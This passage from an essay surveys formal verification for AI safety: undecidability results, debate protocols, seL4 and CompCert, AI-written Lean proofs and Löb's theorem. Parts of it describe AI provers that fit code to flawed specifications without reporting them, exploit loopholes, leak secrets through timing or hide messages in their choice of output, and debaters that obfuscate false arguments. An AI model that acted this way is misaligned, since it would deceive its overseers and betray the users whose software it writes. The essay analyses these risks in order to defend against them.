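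The proof turns any decision method into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose program *q* has the property and a program that never outputs anything lacks it. Given any program *x* and input *w*, write a new program that runs *x* on *w*, ignores the result, and then behaves like *q*. If *x* halts on *w*, the new program has the property. If *x* runs forever, the new program never outputs anything and therefore lacks it. Anyone who could decide whether the new program has the property could also decide whether *x* halts. (If the silent program is the one that has the property, the same argument works with a *q* that lacks it.)

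Both theorems concern methods that must give the right answer for *every* program. We can still prove that a particular program will stop, such as one that counts to ten. We can also build a checker that accepts programs that come with a valid proof and rejects all others. This checker will reject some good programs, but it won't accept a bad one. Rice's theorem means that no checker can be both sound and complete for all programs, but a builder only needs a sound checker that accepts enough programs to be useful.

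It is easy to write a program whose behavior nobody knows how to prove. For example, a short program can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halt when it finds one. Whether such a number exists has been an open question since 1742, so nobody knows whether the program halts. An engineer who needs a guarantee can avoid the problem by making sure nothing important depends on that search.

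### Whether every correct program has a provable equivalent

The second reader in the 2010 discussion made the bolder conjecture that for every correct program, some provably correct program does the same thing with only slightly more resources.

There is often a simple way to build a provably correct program around one that nobody can prove correct. Suppose the unproven program sorts lists quickly. We run it and check that its output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If the output fails the check, or the program takes too long, we sort the list again with a slower method that has a proof. The combined program is provably correct, and as long as the fast program works, the only extra computation is the check. The same approach works for any task where answers are quick to check and a proven method is available as a backup.

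Practical experience also gives the conjecture some support. CompCert, a compiler that translates code into machine instructions, has a machine-checked proof of correctness. In tests published in 2009, the code it produced was on average 12 percent slower than code from the popular compiler gcc at its second optimization level. Proving a program correct can add much more to the human effort than to the running time, and the proof can be much longer than the program. The original proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code.

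A program with a proof of correctness is sometimes much slower than one without. In 1976 Gary Miller published a test for prime numbers that is always correct if a generalized version of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody has proved, is true. It takes roughly *n*⁴ steps for a number with *n* binary digits. A later test, AKS, needs no unproved assumption but takes roughly *n*⁶ steps. For a number with 1,000 binary digits, that is about a million times as many, ignoring constants. In practice, people often avoid this slowdown by using methods that usually find a short certificate that a number is prime, and then checking the certificate.

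As a claim about *every* program, the conjecture is false. Take any formal system that proves only truths, and list the programs that it proves will halt on every input: *f*<sub>1</sub>, *f*<sub>2</sub>, *f*<sub>3</sub> and so on. Now define

*E*(*n*) = *f*<sub>*n*</sub>(*n*) + 1.

A program can compute *E* by searching through proofs until it finds *f*<sub>*n*</sub> and then running it. The program always halts, because every program on the list does. But *E* differs from *f*<sub>1</sub> at input 1, from *f*<sub>2</sub> at input 2, and so on, so no program that computes *E* is on the list. This means the system can't prove that any program computing *E* always halts, however many resources the program uses. A stronger system may be able to prove this, but we can construct another function like *E* for that system.

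Few people would want to compute *E* for any other reason, so the conjecture may still hold for most useful programs. The conjecture is harder to apply to neural networks, because nobody has defined a correct answer for many of their tasks. Tegmark suggests having powerful networks discover algorithms and write them out as verified software, which we would deploy instead of the networks. He conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can export this way. If he is wrong, using only verified software could mean giving up much of what the networks can do.

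### Claims that safe or general AI is undecidable

Several papers apply these theorems to AI. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI will harm people. Their argument uses a program that runs another program to the end and then does something harmful. It causes harm only if the other program halts, so deciding whether it is harmful would solve the halting problem. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the general conclusion. He argues that Rice's theorem doesn't always settle whether a machine's trait is decidable, so deciding whether an arbitrary machine is moral or contained is not necessarily impossible.

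Majumdar (2026) makes a similar claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *The Relativity of AGI*. He defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, how likely each task is, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. He uses Rice's theorem to argue that no program can be a sound and complete test for AGI, and concludes that an AI can't rely on such a test when it improves itself.

This argument has a gap because Majumdar considers only agents that stay within a budget, whereas Rice's theorem is about all programs. The theorem's proof uses a program that first runs an arbitrary other program, which could exceed any budget. If the budget and the number of tasks are both finite, one could in principle calculate an agent's score by working through everything it might do. The argument might work for tasks of unlimited size, but even then it would rule out only a test that is both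 sound and complete.

Gumbau Mezquita reaches the broadest conclusion, that no AI can be both fully general and verifiably safe as it changes. Part of his argument is about verifiers that observe a system on a limited set of inputs and approve it if it behaves correctly on all of them. For any such verifier, he constructs a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on the rest. This is a good reason not to rely on testing alone. But he also claims that every verifier that finishes in finite time must work this way, which isn't true of a proof checker. A proof checker reads a program and a proof instead of observing the program's behavior, so it isn't limited to the inputs that somebody has tried.

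### Systems that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the undecidability results and propose to avoid them through design. Their paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, calls a system aligned if every output passes a test called a judge function. It recommends building systems from parts already proved to be aligned, using only operations that preserve alignment, and requiring every system to halt.

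A standard neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of operations, and a language model halts because its developers limit the length of its answers. But an agent that calls the model repeatedly might run forever, so Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that eventually forces the agent into a final state.

If a system halts, it can check each output before releasing it. Melo and colleagues propose a filter that replaces any output the judge function rejects with a safe one the function accepts. Every released output then passes the judge function, though the system may not be much use if the filter replaces most of its answers. They acknowledge that halting doesn't make a system aligned, and that the main practical difficulty is writing the judge function.

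They also claim that guaranteeing that a system halts makes its other properties decidable. This is true if the inputs have a fixed length, because one could in principle try them all, although there are about 10<sup>301</sup> possible inputs of 1,000 bits. But it is false if inputs can be any length. For any program *M*, we can write a program *P* that takes a number *n*, runs *M* for *n* steps, and prints 1 if *M* has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. *P* halts on every input, and it always prints 0 exactly when *M* never halts. So no program can decide for every *M* whether *P* always prints 0, because that would solve the halting problem.

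Gumbau Mezquita raises a related objection. A program can in principle check one particular finite machine, but no program can decide whether an arbitrary safety condition holds for finite machines of every size. He argues that a self-modifying AI would need a guarantee that covers every size. A builder who plans to run one fixed machine does not need that guarantee, and can sometimes still prove a specific condition for every size.

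### Questioning a stronger prover

Some true claims may have no proof short enough to write down. For example, a proof that White can force a win from a complicated chess position may have to include a reply to every move Black could make, at every turn. But a verifier that can ask the prover questions may not need to see the whole proof.

For example, suppose a color-blind woman has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her, and a friend claims that they are different colors. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her friend whether she swapped them. If the balls were identical, her friend could only guess, and would have less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. So 20 correct answers in a row can convince her that the balls differ, even though she can't see the difference herself.

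In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited time and a source of random numbers questions a prover with unlimited computing power. If the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier with high probability. If it is false, no prover has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier, who can make that chance smaller by repeating the process.

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that a fast verifier can settle in this way. PSPACE is the class that a computer working alone could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it took longer than the age of the universe. "Fast" and "reasonable" mean that the time or memory needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. PSPACE includes working out which player can force a win in many board games, if the number of moves is limited.

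The most important step in the proof uses a method for checking a sum that has too many terms to add up. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan had discovered this method shortly before. As a small example, let *g*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + 3*xy*, and suppose the prover claims that the four values of *g* with *x* and *y* each equal to 0 or 1 add up to 7.

1. The prover sends the formula *s*(*x*) = *g*(*x*, 0) + *g*(*x*, 1), which is 7*x*. The verifier checks that *s*(0) + *s*(1) = 7.
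2. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and calculates that *s*(5) = 35. The prover now has to show that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 35.
3. The prover sends the formula *t*(*y*) = *g*(5, *y*), which is 10 + 15*y*. The verifier checks that *t*(0) + *t*(1) = 35.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 4, and compares *t*(4) with *g*(5, 4), which it calculates for itself. Both are 70, so it accepts the claim.

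A prover that claims a total of 8 has to send a false formula for *s*, such as 8*x*, because 7*x* would fail the first check. Two different formulas of this kind agree at only a few numbers, so the false one will almost certainly give a wrong value at a random number. Here 8*x* gives 40 instead of 35. The prover then needs another false formula to support that value, and the verifier can catch the error in the last step with one calculation. With 100 variables, the sum has about 10<sup>30</sup> terms, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds of questions.

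Shamir's theorem weakens another of Gumbau Mezquita's arguments, which is that no verifier can efficiently check every finite system because checking even one can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE. The conclusion is probably right for a verifier working alone, but a weak verifier can check answers to exactly these problems if it can question a strong enough prover. The prover still has to solve them, and nobody knows how to build a machine that could do so for large, difficult cases.

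### Debate

Interactive proofs require precise mathematical questions. In the 2018 paper "AI safety via debate", Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a similar method for questions that call for human judgment. Two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards whichever one the judge finds more convincing. The researchers hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one.

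Suppose one AI claims that a company can withdraw from a 400-page contract, and cites clause 212. Its opponent replies that clause 390 cancels clause 212 in this situation. The judge only has to read two clauses rather than 400 pages. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that if both sides argue perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, compared with only those in NP if the judge reads just one side's written argument.

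*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) examines how much of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose the question is what a circuit with a billion logic gates outputs. One debater writes down the value at every gate. If the final answer is wrong, at least one gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, and the opponent gives that gate's number. The judge reads 33 bits: 30 for the gate's number and 3 for the values of its two inputs and its output. With *s* gates, the judge needs about log<sub>2</sub> *s* + 3 bits, so doubling the circuit's size adds only one bit.

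Gumbau Mezquita objects that in debate and similar methods, a judge weaker than the AI sees only part of what the AI does, so the AI can misbehave in the rest. He adds that if the judge is strong enough to see everything, somebody has to verify the judge. But his argument about weak judges assumes that the judge decides in advance which part to look at. In a debate, the opponent chooses that part after hearing the claim, much as the checker in Freivalds' test makes its random choices after the solver has produced the matrix.

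Experiments with debate so far are encouraging but limited. Irving, Christiano and Amodei used an image classifier as the judge and showed it only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The classifier identified the digit correctly 59 percent of the time when the pixels were random and 89 percent when two debaters who could see the whole image chose them. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges hadn't read. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60 to 88 percent and that of weaker language models from 48 to 76 percent. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 about 10 percent more accurately after hearing two opposing AI advisers than after hearing one.

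In the tests with images and stories, the judge was weaker mainly because it had less information, and the debaters could help by revealing a pixel or quoting the text. It may be much harder for a judge to assess an argument it isn't clever enough to follow. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind tried a wider range of tasks and found that debate consistently worked better than a single AI adviser that might be arguing for the wrong answer. But when the debaters had no extra information, debate wasn't consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

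### Errors that nobody can find

Debate works only if the opponent can find the flaw in a false argument. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into so many plausible steps that neither side can find the wrong one.

For example, let *N* be the product of two primes with 300 digits each, and suppose a debater claims that *N* is prime. The debater divides the possible factors up to the square root of *N* into 1,000 ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. The opponent can tell that *N* isn't prime, because quick tests can show this without finding the factors. But no known method can find the range with the factor in a reasonable time. If the rules require the opponent to name the false claim, it will probably lose. In this case the opponent could show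 the judge the quick test instead, but many false arguments have no such simple refutation.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the opponent's task. One AI, the prover, still breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, and doesn't have to say which is false. To win, the prover has to show that the estimates are wrong. In the example, the estimator could say that each range has a 99.9 percent chance of containing no factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't show that any estimate is wrong.

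The method also requires arguments to be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. The argument about *N* is very unstable, because a difference too small for either side to detect would decide the debate. If we treat the 1,000 claims as independent and give each a 99.9 percent chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is 37 percent. If each has a 99.99 percent chance, it is 90 percent.

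Under the paper's assumptions, an honest prover can always win if it can break a stable argument into solvable parts. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as the prover. A prover with an unstable argument loses on average even if its claim is true, because the method can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

A true claim may have both stable and unstable arguments. If *N* were prime, the prover would do better to give a short certificate, which exists for every prime, than to argue from the 1,000 ranges. Nobody knows how often a stronger AI could find stable arguments for its answers to the questions people most want to ask it, such as whether its design for a successor is safe.

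## What a proof of correctness leaves unproved

A program can have a valid proof and still fail, because every proof relies on some things that nobody has proved. These make up the trusted base, which includes the specification, the model of the machine and its surroundings, and the proof checker.

### The trusted base

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the trusted base of a real system, the verified operating-system kernel. Its developers assume that about 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors are correct, and so are about 1,200 lines that start the kernel up. They assume that the hardware behaves as their model predicts, and that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. They consider the list an advantage, because anyone who wants to trust the system can concentrate on a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines.

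The specification may not describe what people wanted. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from IronFleet, a verified library that keeps copies of a service on several servers. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and a client that gets no reply will usually send its request again. IronFleet recognized these duplicates, so a request to add one to a counter took effect only once. But its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification.

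IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap. They had promised a property called linearizability, which they understood not to cover repeated requests, and they said the service using the library could remove duplicates itself. Fonseca and colleagues thought most programmers would expect the library to do that. The two groups disagreed about what the specification should guarantee, which a proof can't settle.

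The model of the machine may also be wrong. The verified compiler CompCert once produced a PowerPC instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, a number too large for the instruction's signed 16-bit field. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) traced the error to CompCert's formal description of the processor, which left out the field's size limit. The proof was valid, but only for a processor without that limit. The mistake did little harm because the assembler, which handles the next stage of translation, rejected the instruction.

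Some models leave out a whole aspect of the machine, such as timing. In attacks such as Spectre, revealed in 2018, a program works out secrets from how long certain operations take. seL4 has a proof that secrets don't leak, but the proof doesn't cover timing. According to Sison (2026), current work to prove that seL4 prevents timing leaks relies entirely on a new "hardware–software contract", an agreement about details of the processor's behavior that programmers normally ignore.

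Finally, the checker may accept a bad proof. Fonseca and colleagues found two faults in the tools around IronFleet's verifier that could let incorrect programs pass. Incompatible software libraries triggered one, and an operating-system signal during verification triggered the other. The small kernel of a proof assistant can be faulty too. In 2020 Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, the proof assistant used for CompCert. One bug could make Coq confuse the values of a data type with hundreds of cases, which made it possible to prove a false statement. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so one such proof makes every statement provable.

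Even the logic a proof relies on can be wrong. In the early 1970s Jean-Yves Girard found a contradiction in the first version of Per Martin-Löf's type theory, an ancestor of the logics in Coq and Lean, and Martin-Löf had to revise it. seL4's developers think it very unlikely that their logic or checker is wrong. They advise anyone concerned about the proof to worry first about the hardware and the unverified code.

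### Proof as a social process

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), published thirty years before seL4's developers finished their proof, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". They thought its supporters had misunderstood mathematics. In their account, mathematicians believe a theorem because they have explained the proof to one another, put it in their own words, generalized it and used it in other work, not because somebody has checked a long chain of formal steps.

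This process also corrects mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. De Millo and colleagues describe an American and a Japanese group of topologists who reached contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, but neither group could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group went back to reconsider only after a third group confirmed the American result.

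De Millo and colleagues argued that a formal verification can't go through this process because it is too long and tedious for anyone to read, let alone explain to a friend. People have to take it on faith or reject it. They added that real programs have complicated specifications and keep changing.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor* that they had made excellent observations but drawn some wrong conclusions. He objected to their false choice between sensible engineering without any verification and an unrealistic kind of verification that only its most naive supporters wanted.

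Their examples also support machine checking at least as well as they support conversation. If the topologists had written out both proofs in full, a checker could have identified the wrong one. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a machine-checked proof of the four-color theorem, which Kempe had failed to prove. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says that proof is about 60,000 lines long. The group's own proof for seL4 would make a stack of paper half a meter high, but nobody has to read it because a machine checks it.

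But somebody does have to read the specification and decide whether it is what people want, and the checker can't help with that. De Millo and colleagues were right about this part, since people become confident in a specification by reading it, arguing about it and using it.

Their objection about change was partly right too. Klein (2009) reports that adding a simple feature to seL4 took one day of programming and less than a week of proof work. Another change affected less than 5 percent of the code but broke assumptions used in many parts of the proof. Repairing the proof took about a year of one person's work, or 17 percent of the original effort.

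### Programs and physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more radical objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that the idea of verifying programs rests on confusing them with algorithms. We can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program makes a physical machine behave in a certain way, and we can learn how physical things behave only from experience. Fetzer concluded that verification can't guarantee what a program will do, even in theory.

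The article caused an uproar. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published it, complained that Fetzer had misrepresented the goal of the letter's signatories, who were not seeking an absolute guarantee. Peter Ladkin (2019) offers a short refutation in *Fetzer*. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and every program, including one running on a real machine, meets the specification "true". This refutes the claim that verification is impossible, but only by using a specification that requires nothing of the program.

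Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, the proof assistant used for seL4, gives a better answer in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025). He points out that physicists have always proved theorems about mathematical models of the world and then checked the predictions by observation. Newton's laws aren't exactly true, but they are accurate enough to land people on the Moon. A proof that a program is correct is also a theorem about a model, and its predictions can be checked by testing. Fetzer's argument works only against the claim that a proof makes testing unnecessary.

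seL4's developers don't claim this. Paulson asked Klein what they still test, and the answer included the parts that the proof takes for granted, the kernel's speed, and whether its interface does what they intended. seL4's own list also concedes much of Fetzer's point, since a cosmic ray can change the contents of memory whatever anyone has proved.

Testing helps less than this comparison with physics suggests. After an hour's drive, a driver can guess how an ordinary car will behave on a steep hill. Paulson, however, compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it. A proof can rule out that kind of failure in the program, but it might also occur in parts of the trusted base, where people still have to rely on tests.

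### The record of verified software

seL4 is the best-documented case of what a large proof costs. The design and programming took a little over two years of one person's work. The proof took about twenty, of which nine went into general tools and methods that other projects could use. Klein estimated that a similar kernel would need about six years of proof work, and at that price the whole project would cost about twice as much as ordinary development.

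In return, the developers know that the C code can do only what the specification allows. As long as the assumptions hold, no user program, however malicious, can crash the kernel or trap it in an endless loop. Trustworthy Systems has also removed one large assumption since 2009. Its *The seL4 verification project* reports that, for some processors, the group has proved that the compiler translated the kernel correctly.

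The proof also turned up many mistakes. Student projects and an adaptation of the kernel to another processor had revealed 16 defects before verification of the C code began in earnest, and verification revealed another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification and similar slips, but many could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. An earlier stage of the proof compared the detailed design with the specification and led to about 500 changes to them, about half to fix bugs.

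Yang and colleagues compared verified and unverified code more directly by testing CompCert and unverified compilers in the same way. Their program Csmith writes random C programs. They compiled each one with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If two compilers gave the same output and a third didn't, the third was probably wrong. Unrelated compilers never gave the same wrong answer, unlike the students' programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Over three years the group reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler it tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

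CompCert also produced wrong code, but all six bugs responsible were in its front end, which translates C into a simpler form and had not been fully verified. One affected the comparison −1 ≤ (1 && *x*). The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true, but CompCert's code treated it as false. Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in the verified middle part, which makes programs faster, although they had found such bugs in that part of every other compiler they tested. CompCert's developer fixed the front end and verified more of it. The group then used about six years of processor time to test a version still in development and found no more wrong code.

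This is strong evidence, though Csmith's programs contained no decimal fractions, text strings or recursion, so Csmith couldn't find bugs in how CompCert handles those. CompCert's theorem also covers only the code that the compiler produces, and doesn't guarantee that it will always produce code. In a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, someone who had worked on CompCert thanked the testers for finding cases in which a later version stopped with an internal error.

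Fonseca and colleagues looked at three harder targets, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which coordinate several servers over a network. They found 16 bugs across the three systems.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, the disk and other resources | 11 | A server erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
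| Specifications | 2 | A check in a client program tested something that was already certain to be true |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could pass an incorrect program |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

The protocols are the rules by which the servers reach agreement. Well-established systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, but Fonseca and colleagues found none in the verified systems, although they searched specifically for them during a study that took more than eight months. The errors they did find were mostly in a few hundred lines where verified code meets everything else. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed a network that never loses or repeats messages, but Chapar sent its messages by a method that does both, so a user could see a reply without the message it answered.

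One bug appeared in code generated directly from a verified program. If one of Verdi's servers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server crashed when trying to bring it up to date, because a function used up the memory available to it. The proof showed that the function's result was right, but not that the machine had enough memory to compute it.

The three systems were research prototypes, and 16 bugs are too few for precise conclusions about where errors occur. Still, both studies suggest that proof nearly eliminates errors in what it covers and leaves the rest about as buggy as other software. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code of the three, had none of the 11 bugs in connecting code.

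*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) describes considerable disagreement about whether proof is practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects. It can be practical for small components that many people use. All the major web browsers now contain cryptographic code generated by Fiat Cryptography, a compiler with a machine-checked proof.

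### Proofs written by AI

Language models are changing how much work a proof takes. The largest test of this from 2025 is *A benchmark for vericoding*, which contains 12,504 specifications, of which 3,029 are in Dafny, 2,334 in a version of Rust called Verus, and 7,141 in Lean. The success rates that Tegmark quotes, from 27 percent in Lean to 82 percent in Dafny, come from this benchmark.

The languages are hard to compare because their tasks differ and because Dafny passes most of the proof to an automatic solver, which often needs only hints. In Lean, the model has to write much more of the argument itself. Models have improved a great deal since September 2025, so the rates are probably out of date. But a program counts as a success if the checker accepts it, even if it exploits a faulty specification, as the program that always returned an empty list did. Giving the models a plain-English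 description of each task made no significant difference to their scores, which isn't surprising, since the checker doesn't use the description.

Most of these tasks are small and self-contained, whereas the proof for seL4 depends on more than 150 facts about the kernel that must stay true together. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) therefore also uses Dalek Bench, which tests whether a model can complete or repair Lean proofs in an existing codebase.

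AI has also verified at least one substantial piece of software. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, had Claude rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. This theorem alone doesn't establish that the files get smaller, because it would also be true of a program that leaves every file unchanged. Kiran Gopinathan then tested the library with a huge number of random inputs. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs, and a way to crash an unverified part of the library. Although an AI wrote this proof, the bugs were in the same places as in Fonseca and colleagues' study.

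In mathematics, the statement of a theorem serves as the specification, and it can be too weak in the same way. In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave one of Erdős's open problems to Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic. Within hours Aristotle produced a proof that Lean accepted. Mathematicians then realized that Erdős had posed the problem in three papers and left out an important condition in two of them. Aristotle had proved the easier version, which follows from a known result.

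Something similar happened in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 and Aristotle produced a Lean proof for another of Erdős's problems. His original wording allowed trivial answers, so people first had to agree on what he had probably meant. Lean can guarantee that a proof is correct, but not that the statement it proves is the interesting one.

### When proofs are cheap and specifications are not

For seL4, the specification took about four months of one person's work, and the proof took about sixty times as much. If AI could write such proofs with almost no human effort, most of the work of verification would disappear, leaving mainly the writing and reading of specifications. Klein accepts a cynic's complaint that a proof shows only that the program has the same bugs as the specification, but replies that seL4's specification is a third as long as its C code and much easier to think about.

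But making proofs easier to produce could also make specifications worse. When people verify a program they have already written, a mistake in the specification often makes the proof fail, and they have to find out why. Many corrections to seL4's specification and design came about this way. An AI that writes the program and the proof together can instead change the program until it fits the mistaken specification, without reporting the problem, and nobody will notice the mistake.

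A system can exploit a loophole in a specification without any bad intentions. If developers reward it for programs that pass the checker, programs that use the loophole will often be shorter and easier to prove than programs that do what the developers intended. For example, a specification might require a program to work only on lists that are in strictly increasing order and contain a repeated item. No list meets both conditions, so every program satisfies the specification. Dafny and Lean also have commands, useful for unfinished work, that make the checker accept a step without proof, so whoever runs the checker has to make sure the final version contains none.

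A prover that wanted to cause harm could do so without breaking the specification. Suppose a program must answer "yes" if a password is right and "no" otherwise. The prover could write one that always gives the correct answer but takes slightly longer for each correct letter at the start of the guess. For a password of eight lowercase letters, an attacker would normally have to try up to 26<sup>8</sup>, or about 209 billion, possibilities. Using the delays, the attacker can find one letter at a time, in at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses. The proof would still be valid because the specification doesn't cover running time.

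The choice among correct answers can also carry information. If a delivery company's program may return any of 1,024 routes tied for shortest, it can send an accomplice a ten-bit message with each choice. The company could prevent this by requiring the alphabetically first one, but only if someone has thought of the danger.

People can test a specification before relying on it by running it on examples with known answers, proving that it has consequences they expect, or using it in a larger proof. Anyone who had tried to prove from IronFleet's specification alone that a counter built on IronFleet never counts a request twice would have failed. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that automates another method, which they call negative testing. The tool disables parts of a program and checks whether the rest still passes verification. If it does, the specification may not require what the disabled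 part did.

Negative testing can detect a gap like IronFleet's because IronFleet's programmers handled duplicates in their code, even though the specification didn't require it. The method would probably have found nothing in a program written only to satisfy the specification, because that program wouldn't have contained the extra code. Negative testing is therefore more useful if people apply it to a program by somebody who understood what the program was for, before they give the specification to an AI.

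## Whether a reasoner can prove a stronger reasoner trustworthy

A specification for sorting defines exactly which outputs are acceptable. But if the successor is a reasoner, it will make decisions its builder never thought of, and a proof that it is trustworthy has to cover those too.

### Trust without prediction

Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves against Garry Kasparov. If they could have, they would have been able to play as well as it did. But they knew how the program searched through moves, which gave them good reason to believe it would try to win and would be good at it. The article *Vingean reflection* uses this example to explain a principle named after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. An agent that designs another agent has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the other will do.

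The principle is about prediction in practice, since even the clerk with a pencil could work out a chess program's moves given centuries. A builder that wants to trust a smarter successor therefore has to rely on general facts about it, such as what it aims for and when it allows itself to act.

*New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announces a paper on this problem by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. Much of the research concerns agents that act only when they have a formal proof that the action is good. Real AI systems don't work like this, but such agents are simple enough to prove exact theorems about.

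### Löb's theorem

An agent that relies on proofs would like to know that whatever its logic proves is true. Löb's theorem implies that the logic can't prove this about itself.

Let *T* be a consistent formal system that includes the usual axioms about adding and multiplying whole numbers. Write □*P* for "*T* has a proof of *P*". This is a statement that *T* can reason about, because we can encode proofs as numbers. In 1955 Martin Löb proved that

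if *T* proves □*P* → *P*, then *T* proves *P*.

In words, *T* can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true" only when it can prove *P* anyway. The argument uses three facts about proofs:

- If *T* proves *P*, then *T* also proves □*P*, because checking a proof is a finite calculation.
- *T* proves that if □(*P* → *Q*) and □*P*, then □*Q*.
- *T* proves that if □*P*, then □□*P*.

It also uses a self-referential sentence *L*, "if *L* has a proof, then *P*". Gödel's methods let us construct *L* so that *T* proves *L* ↔ (□*L* → *P*). Suppose *T* proves □*P* → *P*.

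1. *L* implies □*L* → *P*. By the first two facts, □*L* therefore implies □□*L* → □*P*.
2. By the third fact, □*L* implies □□*L*. Combining this with step 1, □*L* implies □*P*.
3. We supposed that □*P* implies *P*, so □*L* implies *P*.
4. Step 3 is exactly what *L* says, so *T* has now proved *L*.
5. By the first fact, *T* also proves □*L*. By step 3, it proves *P*.

If *P* is the statement "0 = 1", then □*P* → *P* means that *T* never proves 0 = 1, so *T* is consistent. If *T* proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1. So a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

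Willard, in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, describes weaker systems, based on subtraction and division, that can verify certain forms of their own consistency. The tradeoff is that they can't prove that every two numbers have a product. They are also too weak to prove the standard principle that whatever they prove is true, so they wouldn't help an agent much.

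### An agent that acts only on proofs

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what Löb's theorem means for an agent that builds other agents. They called their subject "tiling" because they wanted each agent to pass its important properties on to the next, as a pattern repeats from tile to tile.

Suppose an agent called Ada controls the gates of a dam. Let *G* be the statement that the town below stays dry. Ada takes an action *b* only if *T* proves *b* → *G*, meaning that if she takes the action, the town stays dry. She has designed a faster successor, Ben, who follows the same rule and uses the same logic. It seems obvious that she should approve him, and her argument would go like this:

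1. Ben's code allows him to take an action *b* only if *T* proves *b* → *G*.
2. If *T* proves *b* → *G*, then *b* → *G* is true.
3. So whatever Ben does, the town will stay dry.

But Ada also has to prove this in *T*, and step 2 has the form □*P* → *P*. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove step 2 for a particular action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. Ada would have to examine everything Ben might ever do, which she can't do under the Vingean principle. She can't approve an exact copy of herself either, so the difficulty doesn't come from Ben being smarter. It also affects Gödel machines, which rewrite themselves only after proving that the change is worthwhile.

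Ada could avoid the problem by using a stronger logic than Ben's. Let *T*<sub>0</sub> be ordinary arithmetic, and let *T*<sub>1</sub> be *T*<sub>0</sub> plus the assumption that whatever *T*<sub>0</sub> proves is true. If Ada uses *T*<sub>1</sub> and Ben uses *T*<sub>0</sub>, step 2 is one of her axioms. We can define *T*<sub>2</sub>, *T*<sub>3</sub> and so on in the same way. But each generation can then prove less than its parent, even if it is faster. If Ada starts with *T*<sub>100</sub>, her successor has to use *T*<sub>99</sub>, and after a hundred generations the last one uses *T*<sub>0</sub> and can't approve a successor.

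### Partial repairs

One way to keep the supply of logics from running out is to have no lowest one. The tiling paper considered a "waterfall" of theories, in which each theory vouches for the next and the sequence never ends. The simplest version starts from Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, and defines

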